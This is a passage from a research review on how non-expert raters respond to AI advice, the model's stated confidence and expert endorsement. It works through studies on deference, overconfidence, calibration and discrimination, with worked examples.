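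The objection also weakens one of Marcoccia and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people who deferred to it can't have been delegating sensibly. But by Guo and colleagues' standard, this judges participants in hindsight, because nobody had told them that the questions were chosen to defeat the model. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time should stop saying "I don't know", since answering is the better choice above 50% accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the rate of declining to answer would fall as much if the AI were usually correct.

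These experiments don't show that deferring to AI is irrational or that it makes people less accurate overall. They give stronger evidence that people are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the share of wrong answers that people accept does not depend directly on how many answers are wrong. That share could change if people adjusted to a more accurate system, but they would probably adjust by checking less.

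Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people with an AI assistant that was right about half the time. In their first study, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a gap of only 13 points.

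People with an AI assistant had an accuracy of 71.0% when it would give the right answer and 31.5% when it would give the wrong one, compared with 45.8% for people without AI. An assistant that was wrong half the time therefore still raised average accuracy slightly, to about 51%. It also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

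The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. But the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that some people accepted an error when they would have done better alone, on puzzles they could have checked with a little arithmetic.

Many participants could check the advice when they had a reason to. In Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. Their acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points higher for right advice than for wrong advice, compared with 8 points in the control group. The study combined payment with feedback, so it's not clear how much each contributed.

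On an unfamiliar task, even a motivated rater can't redo the arithmetic, and she may never learn which answers were right. Often the most useful thing she can do is say that she doesn't know, so that whoever collects the ratings can ask an expert. If she instead approves an answer because it sounds confident, her rating looks the same as one from somebody who checked.

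## The case that people trust their own judgment too much

According to a third account, raters usually make the opposite mistake, giving good advice too little weight because they overrate what they already know. For example, a rater might mark an AI's correct answer about a tax rule wrong because it conflicts with what she believed. If this account is right, we should expect raters to reject many correct answers, most often when they feel sure of themselves, whether or not they have good reason to.

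### Egocentric discounting

*Egocentric discounting* is the tendency to give your own opinion more weight than someone else's equally good one. It would explain why people in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, when 50% would usually have been better. Yaniv attributes this tendency to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. People rarely ignore advice altogether, though. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely.

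The cost of discounting depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose a judge and an adviser are each typically wrong by 10 years when they date historical events, and their errors are independent. If the judge moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the advice, the typical error (the root mean square) is

√[(1 − *w*)² × 10² + *w*² × 10²]

This comes to 7.6 years at a weight of 30% and 7.1 at the ideal 50%, so discounting a peer's advice adds very little to the judge's error. But if the adviser's typical error is only 5 years, the best weight is 80%, which gives an error of 4.5 years. A judge who still moves 30% of the way would have an error of 7.2. People do give more weight to better advisers, but even at the 48% that Bailey and colleagues found for advisers described as high-quality, the error would be 5.7.

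### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Some researchers think people are especially unwilling to take advice from machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this *algorithm aversion*. *Knowing About Knowing* summarises their finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its advice.

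Logg and colleagues found that advice influenced people more when it came from an algorithm than from a person, an effect they called *algorithm appreciation*. They also found that experts may discount algorithmic advice more than laypeople do.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people react to errors they can see, but a rater on an unfamiliar task seldom finds out that the AI was wrong. Algorithm appreciation is also compatible with egocentric discounting. Someone who moves 30% of the way towards a person's advice and 40% towards an algorithm's prefers the algorithm, but may still give it too little weight.

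### Overrating yourself or distrusting the AI

If someone hardly responds to good advice, she may distrust the adviser or overrate her own evidence. Her answer stays close to her own opinion in both cases, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to separate the two in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026).

In July 2024, researchers asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and saw the probability that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, assigned to each one being true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities and told participants so. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. They earned more for accurate answers and learned the correct answer after each statement.

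Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as they would have scored by copying GPT-4o (73.3%). When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own research was useful. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They were also too sure of their own conclusions. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

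To find out why people responded too little to GPT-4o, the researchers needed to know how strong people's own evidence was. In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged some statements with GPT-4o's probability and others knowing only what share of all the statements were true. Answers to the second set showed how good people's own evidence tends to be for a given amount of effort. By comparing the spread of answers in the two sets, the researchers estimated how people combine their own evidence with GPT-4o's probability. They call people *overconfident* if their answers change too much when their own evidence changes, and say they show *AI neglect* if their answers change too little when the AI's probability changes.

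A simpler version of their model shows how either bias can lead to the same mistake. In this version, people raise their own odds to one power and the AI's to another before multiplying them. Both powers should be 1 if the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common. For these participants, the powers were 1.6 and 0.8. Say a participant's search suggests that a statement is 70% likely to be true, while the AI gives it 20%. The correct odds are 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, or about 37%, so she should call it false. Instead she arrives at

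(7/3)^1.6 × (1/4)^0.8 ≈ 1.28

which is a probability of 56%, and calls it true. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, the powers were 0.87 and 0.26. With the same evidence, a radiologist would arrive at 59%, mostly because of giving the AI too little weight.

In the full model, correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their AI neglect would have raised it by only 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, convincing a non-expert rater that the AI is accurate would help little, and she would instead need to learn how weak her own evidence is. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

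Confident predictions also reduced effort. Seeing GPT-4o's probability made participants spend about 7 seconds less on a statement when the probability was above 75%, and 1 second less when it was between 25% and 75%. This fits the second account, but it's also partly sensible, because there is less to gain from checking an answer that is probably right. The researchers estimate that the lost effort lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by only 0.1 points across all statements, though by 2.7 points when the AI was confident that a statement was false. Participants checked less when the AI was confident, but they still gave its answer too little weight.

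Under-reliance on GPT-4o reduced participants' accuracy only slightly, since perfect use of the evidence would have added just 2.2 points. The loss is probably larger with better models. On a sample of the same statements, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right 86.4% of the time when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would be right 83.0% of the time. Using the same method, they predict that people with GPT-4o would do slightly better than the model alone (74.1% against 73.3%). The prediction assumes that people still respond to a given probability as they did in 2024.

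### Confident accusations

People also gave up accuracy in a lie-detection experiment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to read short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, and to judge whether each was true. Each account came with a fictitious AI's verdict, on a scale from −50 (confident that the account was a lie) to +50 (confident that it was true). Participants answered on the same scale. The AI was 54% accurate for one group and 89% accurate for the other.

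Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, and guessing would give 0.5. The more accurate AI reached 0.90 alone, but participants who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. With the less accurate AI, participants reached 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Laypeople generally do no better than chance at spotting lies, but participants did not seem to know this. They rated the task's difficulty at about 3.6 out of 10. When asked whether they or the AI had performed better, even the group whose AI was 89% accurate rated themselves slightly ahead. People who rated themselves further ahead of the AI disagreed with it more (a correlation of 0.34). They gave these ratings after the task, though, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

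Loconte and colleagues also report that people moved further from the AI's accusations as its confidence rose. This finding is less convincing because the distance can grow even if confidence has no effect on people. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered 0 would be 5 points away from an accusation at −5 and 45 points away from one at −45. The size of disagreements in either direction also rose with confidence for the less accurate AI but not for the more accurate one. The less accurate AI was right 54% of the time, so it is reasonable to doubt its confident accusations.

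The researchers also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring it. They did lose accuracy by overriding the more accurate AI's verdicts. Some may have done this because they were reluctant to call someone a liar, rather than because they overrated their own skill.

### Self-confidence and reliance

If people discount advice because they overrate themselves, those who feel most confident should take the least advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* with RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an answer from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a 2025 model) or DCNet (a specialised puzzle-solving network). They also saw that the AI's past accuracy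 was about 76%.

With each extra point of initial confidence, participants' odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. If someone with a confidence of 3 adopted the AI's answer half the time, someone at 4 would adopt it about 37% of the time and someone at 5 about 25%. Vodrahalli and colleagues found a similar pattern with advice on paintings, cities and other subjects.

Participants were more confident than their accuracy justified. They got only 37.0% of the puzzles right without help, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, still far below 76%. But the study had only 27 participants, and the analysis of confidence was exploratory. The study also doesn't show that participants were wrong to use their confidence when deciding whether to keep an answer. If they were right more often when they felt surer, it was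 sensible to keep those answers more often, even if they were overconfident overall.

Self-confidence also affects whether people ask for advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 200 people plan events such as a camping trip, with the option of reading a plan that GPT-4 had written in early 2024. People asked for the GPT-4 plan more often when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. The researchers had removed an important step from each GPT-4 plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

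In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju looked at overestimation directly. They gave 249 people logic questions with staged AI advice that was right on four out of six questions. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly.

| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | Final accuracy |
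|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 72% |

Rejecting good advice could itself put people in the "too high" group, so these figures don't establish that an illusion of competence makes people reject good advice. Participants estimated their final score after they had seen the advice. Suppose two people have the same opinion of their abilities and both expect to get four answers right. One accepts two pieces of good advice and gets four, so her estimate is accurate. The other rejects the same advice and gets two, so she counts as overestimating herself.

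The researchers also gave some participants a tutorial that revealed their mistakes. Afterwards, those who had overestimated themselves switched to correct advice 36% of the time, up from 24%, though the change did not pass the study's strict statistical test. The accuracy of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. Part of each change would probably have happened without a tutorial, because people who do unusually badly or well on six questions tend to score closer to average on the next six.

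### When a hard task feels easy

Task difficulty might explain why some experiments find too much reliance on advice and others too little. Gino and Moore (2007) reported that people in experiments with blurred photographs gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, whether the advice appeared automatically or they had to ask for it. If blurring a photograph worsens the adviser's guess as much as the person's own, the best weight for the advice is still 50%, but people who notice only their own difficulty will give it more.

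There is now good reason to doubt this result. Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* records who handled the data for the paper. In a 2024 statement there, Moore writes that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. He also writes that a replication failed to confirm the results, and that he is unsure whether the paper's claims are true.

Other experiments, by Cohen and colleagues and by Vodrahalli and colleagues, support the weaker claim that people take more advice when they feel less sure. On this view, how much people defer depends on how hard the task feels. A novice would defer to the AI when she knows a task is beyond her, even if the AI is wrong, and keep her own answer when she mistakes the task for an easy one, even if the AI is right. She may know equally little in both cases. For example, she might approve a faulty proof because she can't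 follow it, then reject a correct answer about whether a landlord can keep a deposit because the question seems like common sense.

Several of the experiments fit this pattern. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without AI often said they didn't know, and people with AI accepted almost anything it told them. Lie detection feels easy, and participants asked to do it overrode an accurate AI. The RAVEN participants were fairly confident even though they got most puzzles wrong, and they gained much less from the AI than they could have.

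Shaw and Nave's experiment fits this case less well. Their puzzles had tempting wrong answers, which should have made people confident and stubborn, yet those who consulted the AI followed nearly all of its right answers. But they had chosen to consult it, and people who ask for advice tend to be less sure of themselves. Raters whose job is to judge AI answers don't get that choice, so some of them would have felt too sure to ask. A better test would give people equally hard questions, make some of the questions seem easy, and measure how often people accept right and wrong answers to each kind.

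## Does a model's stated confidence help raters?

A rater who can't judge an answer, or how much she knows about the subject, could still use the model's stated confidence. This would help her only if that confidence tracks how likely the answer is to be correct and she gives it about the right weight.

### Internal, expressed and inferred confidence

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The model's *internal confidence* is the probability of the letter it chose. Its *expressed confidence* is what it writes about its certainty, such as "80%" or "I'm fairly sure". *Inferred confidence* is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right, based on what the model wrote.

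The probability a model assigns to its answer can differ widely from the confidence its explanation gives a reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, then writes an explanation that leaves the reader 95% sure the answer is right. Chatbot users normally see only the explanation.

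A model's stated confidence is an imperfect guide to its internal confidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that models partly imitate how people express certainty in their training text, and that models such as GPT-4, from 2023, overstated their confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats overconfidence as established, but the work it cites for this is from 2024.

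*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that models can give useful confidence figures when asked, without special training. But rewording the request without changing its meaning could change the figure for the same answer, sometimes enough to move it across a cut-off for acceptance. Confidence can also be estimated by asking the question many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer, but a model can make the same error consistently.

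### How a calibrated model can be unhelpful

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 45 of the 50 easy questions right and 25 of the 50 hard ones, so all three are 70% accurate. They differ only in their stated confidence.

| | Confidence on easy questions (90% right) | Confidence on hard questions (50% right) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 |
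| Model B | 90% | 50% | 0 points | 0.74 |
| Model C | 99% | 95% | 27 points | 0.74 |

Discrimination is again the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, here counting ties as half. To get the calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

For Model C, this is 0.5 × |99 − 90| + 0.5 × |95 − 50| = 27 points.

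Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a rater decide which answers to reject. With Model B, she could accept the answers it gives with 90% confidence and send the rest to an expert. She could do the same with Model C if she knew that its "95%" answers are right only half the time. Otherwise, she would probably accept everything.

### What people infer from an explanation

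Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers. Their 301 participants saw answers from three models, all far weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in 10 subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

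In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models produced by default.

| Model | Accuracy on these questions | Discrimination of internal confidence | Discrimination of inferred confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the *discrimination gap*. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did only slightly better than chance. They also found a *calibration gap*. The calibration error was much larger for inferred confidence than for internal confidence, mostly because people overestimated the models. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the calibration error was about 29 points whether or not participants rated their own expertise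 in the subject highly.

The calibration gap may be larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover the range of the models' internal confidence fairly evenly, so an unusually large share were hard for the models. Someone who expected a typical mix would therefore have overestimated the models' accuracy. This is less of a concern for the discrimination gap, because raising or lowering every estimate by the same amount leaves discrimination unchanged.

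In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations that 179 participants read. Some explanations opened with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

People interpreted the wording as intended, and their estimates rose with the confidence expressed. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although length was not a useful cue. Discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence, so an opening such as "I am sure" was no guide to accuracy. The effect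 of length fits the view that people use cues instead of checking, because a hundred words of reasoning gave them more to check but did not help them find the errors.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

One remedy is to make the wording match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tried a rule with two cut-offs. The explanation should open with "I am not sure" when confidence is below the lower cut-off, "I am somewhat sure" when it is between the two, and "I am sure" when it is above the higher one. Under this rule, people gave better calibrated estimates for all three models and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

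The researchers simulated a system that followed the rule by keeping only the estimates from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the internal confidence. The participants who made those estimates had seen matched and mismatched wording mixed together. People who saw only matched wording might learn to take it more seriously, or might stop noticing it, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

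The rule also failed to improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A non-expert who is warned that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which answer to choose instead. If a model gives A a 40% chance and the other 60% is spread evenly over B, C and D, each of those has a 20% chance, so someone who knows nothing about the subject should still choose A.

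A model's stated confidence is more useful to a rater who only has to approve an answer than to one who must supply her own. If the first rater can reject the answer or pass it to an expert, knowing that it has a 40% chance of being right is enough for her to do so.

### Words or numbers

Verbal expressions of confidence are easy to understand but imprecise. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers that began with different phrases. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Rates varied widely for similar phrases in between, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure", 68% for "I'm fairly sure" and 92% for "I'm quite sure". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may mean little.

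According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2024) found that opening an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but" affected people's trust and reliance, and that the effects depended heavily on the exact phrase. People also differ in what they take "very confident" to mean.

Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, though some researchers prefer labels such as "high" and "low" for non-experts. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) that some studies have counted 75% as high confidence and others as medium, and that people may interpret the same percentage differently. But inconsistent thresholds are at least as much a problem for labels, since a person who sees only "high" can't tell which threshold the designers used. Anyone with the correct answers can also test a percentage by counting how often the model is right when it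 states 75%, whereas testing "fairly sure" requires first agreeing on what it means.

Detailed displays of a model's uncertainty don't necessarily help raters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people where a language model was uncertain. When the display marked uncertainty on individual tokens, people agreed with the AI more often overall, with no sign that they caught more errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Some participants seem to have treated the display as a substitute for looking things up.

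### Confidence that people attribute to AI

People may assume that a system has some confidence even when it expresses none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, registered between 2022 and 2024, in which people watched another agent make decisions and rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the agent judged which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. Participants believed they were watching either another person or a robot, but the same procedure generated the behaviour of both. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

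The difference also appeared when the agents judged which of two countries had the larger population (63 for an algorithm and 59 for a person), but there was no overall difference when they judged emotions from faces. In another experiment, people changed their answers more often after advice from an algorithm than after equally accurate advice from a person.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute confidence to agents they believe are good at the task. To test this, they showed participants two algorithms, one 79% accurate and the other 54%. They then made both equally accurate, and participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident (59 compared with 55). Inferring confidence from past performance is fairly sensible, but people may have much less evidence for believing that a machine must be good at general knowledge.

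Participants also took quick responses as a sign of confidence, which could mislead people about a chatbot that replies quickly on almost any subject. The agents in these experiments were not chatbots and gave no explanations, so the size of the effect could differ for a system that writes fluent prose.

### Assertive answers in training data

When raters produce training data, their response to confidence can affect the model trained on it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked raters to judge them. The raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgments of errors. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency in their overall preference scores.

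Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this process is one reason explanations sound surer than the model's internal probabilities warrant. They also suggest that once a model has selected an answer, it generates the text that best fits that answer, which tends to be text that supports it. They tested neither idea. If training does reward assertiveness, wrong answers will come to sound as sure as right ones, and tone will lose whatever value it had for telling them apart.

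Hosking and colleagues propose using trained and paid annotators, or combining the judgments of several people. Combining judgments won't help much if an assertive tone influences most annotators in the same direction.

### When the confidence is misleading

Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a scripted AI labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in an earlier pilot had solved only about 26% without help.

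The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. People who began with a wrong answer usually corrected it when the AI gave the right answer with high confidence, but usually kept it when the AI gave the right answer with low confidence.

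Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the comparison is closer to one of discrimination. In one set, every right answer was labeled high confidence and every wrong answer low, and in the other the labels were reversed. Few real systems are so extreme. Each participant saw both sets, so the label matched whether the answer was right on only 8 of 15 puzzles. People followed it even though it had almost no validity overall.

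Everyone in the study saw the advice with a label, so the study can't show whether the labels helped or harmed people overall. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and differences between the puzzles could account for some of the 18-point gap.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the AI's average confidence instead. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65% of the time. A scripted AI was 70% accurate for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group. Participants judged 10 practice photographs and then 30 more, and never learned which answers were right.

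In Li and colleagues' first experiment, with 126 participants, only 29% of those with an underconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too low, and 26% of those with an overconfident AI noticed that it was too high. In a second experiment, also with 126 participants, the researchers told people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them the correct answers during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI could then identify the problem.

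| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted, no support | Accuracy gain, no support | Advice adopted, with support | Accuracy gain, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without support, people adopted more of the AI's advice as its stated confidence rose, although the advice was equally accurate in every group. With support, people followed the overconfident AI less readily, but their results barely improved because they rejected more of its right answers. They also trusted the accuracy of its predictions less, although that accuracy had not changed.

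It was reasonable for participants to trust the AI's stated confidence less, but they seem to have treated its overconfidence as a reason to doubt its answers in general. A person who learns that an AI is right 70% of the time when it claims 80% should read "80%" as "70%" and make no other adjustment.

### When raters can test the confidence

The participants who used stated confidence best were those who could see how it related to whether the AI was right. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged 60 answers from a simulated AI and bet up to 10 cents on each judgment. The questions were about invented facts, such as which painting had turned up in a hidden vault in 2020. Participants couldn't know the answers or look them up, so they had only the AI's stated confidence and the correct answer, which they saw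 after each bet.

The AI was right 70% of the time. It gave right answers a confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers a confidence between 20% and 55%. The best strategy was therefore to accept answers with a confidence of 45% or above and reject the rest. The only errors would be accepting wrong answers between 45% and 55%, which made up 10/35 of the wrong answers, or about 9% of all answers. Someone who followed this strategy would judge about 91% of answers correctly.

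Participants judged 89% of the answers correctly, compared with the 70% they would have got by accepting everything. They managed this even though the stated confidence wasn't perfectly calibrated: answers with a stated confidence of 60% were always right, and participants could learn from feedback to accept them. They also had no opinions of their own to overrate, unlike the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues, who relied too much on their own research despite also getting feedback.

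A few confident errors had a lasting effect on trust. Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the 11th to 15th were all wrong with a confidence of at least 70%. For the rest of the game, these participants earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for those who saw no such errors. Participants who instead saw five right answers with very low confidence earned slightly more, 4.2 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that trust had still not recovered after 45 more answers in which confidence was a good guide, although some wariness is reasonable after a run of confident mistakes.

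Feedback doesn't always protect people from misleading confidence. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers reused the noisy photographs from their earlier experiment, again with three versions of VGG-19 and feedback after every photograph. This time, 135 people answered before they saw the network's advice. Some saw only its top choice, while others saw its confidence in every category, in shades of green as before.

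Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate network but lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. The least accurate network also had the worst calibration, which may be why its confidence misled people, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not separate the effects of calibration and accuracy. People may also find it harder to learn what 16 shades of green mean than what a single percentage means.

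Experienced people may largely ignore a model's stated confidence when it is a poor guide. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. Teams gave an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The AI teammates ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, but the confidence scores did little to predict when teams would switch answers.

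One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their choices. Teams most often relied on agreement between the two AIs, followed by their own knowledge. They relied mainly on the confidence scores in only about 2% of choices, or around a dozen, and were right in just over half of those. That is too few to say much about how well such choices turn out. But Gor and colleagues found that the scores were close to useless when players and AIs disagreed, which is when a team most needs guidance.

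In one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the two systems, so there was no reason to think the answer with the higher score was more likely to be correct. The players had seen such failures before and knew enough to judge many answers themselves. A novice seeing the two scores for the first time might well have chosen carbon.

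A non-expert can't run this kind of test alone on an unfamiliar task, but her employer could run it for her by collecting similar questions with known answers, recording how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and giving her the results. A record from trivia questions wouldn't be enough for contract law, because confidence that tracks correctness in one subject may not do so in another. The experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that telling her only that the model is overconfident would be a mistake. She might do better with a corrected figure, such as "when this model states 90% on questions like these, it is right 70% of the time", though Li and colleagues did not test that.

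## Does an expert's endorsement help raters?

Besides telling a non-expert how often a model is right, her employer could ask an expert to check the model's answers and mark the ones that pass. She would then only have to look for the mark. How much the mark should reassure her depends on what the expert did, and people use similar words for quite different kinds of review.

"Written by a doctor" means that an expert produced the answer. "Checked by a doctor" means that an expert read this particular answer and found it acceptable, though the check may have taken an hour or a few seconds. When a hospital puts its name on a chatbot, it endorses the system as a whole, and perhaps nobody has read the answer on the patient's screen. An answer that cites medical journals may have involved no expert, because the AI can choose the citations itself and the cited researchers don't know about the answer.

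An expert's check is potentially the most useful of these signals for a rater who has to accept or reject individual answers, because the expert can pass one answer and fail the next. The hospital's name appears above every answer, so it doesn't help the rater tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What an expert's approval is worth

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, and 80 are right. Two experts each approve 95% of the right answers, but the careful expert approves only 30% of the wrong ones, while the careless expert approves 90%.

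| | Careful expert | Careless expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 80) | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 20) | 6 | 18 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 93% | 81% |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 22% | 67% |

The rater sees the same label, "approved by an expert", whether the expert was careful or careless. The careful expert's approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to about 93%. She learns almost nothing from the careless expert's approval, which raises that chance to only 81%.

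By Bayes' rule, the careful expert's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, and the careless expert's by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A rater can't tell from an expert's qualifications how often that expert approves wrong answers. The rater's employer could estimate this rate by slipping answers with known errors into the expert's pile and counting how many the expert approves.

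A missing label is harder to interpret. If the careful expert has read every answer, the unlabeled ones are right only 22% of the time, and the rater should reject them. If the expert has read only a random few, they probably haven't read a given unlabeled answer, and its chance of being right is still close to 80%.

Often the rater will never see the answers that the expert rejected. Every answer she sees has the label, so it can't help her choose between them, but she is still better off because the expert has filtered out most of the errors. She is unlikely to spot the six that remain, since an expert missed them.

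*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a university economics course that used this kind of filter in 2024/25. The lecturer used Google NotebookLM to turn course documents into podcasts, FAQs and study guides. A named teaching assistant checked everything against the course documents, corrected whatever was vague or didn't fit, and released it as "AI-generated and academically verified". Dang and Nguyen compared the marks of 170 students across two halves of the course and two year groups. Access to the materials was associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, and most of that gain came from the weakest students.

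In interviews and feedback, 36 students said the label gave them a reason to use the materials but didn't stop them from checking. But no group received the same materials without the label or without the corrections, so the gain could come from the corrections, from having extra materials of any kind, or from students moving revision time to the half of the course that had them. The study also can't show what students would do with an error the teaching assistant had missed.

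### Trust in labelled advice

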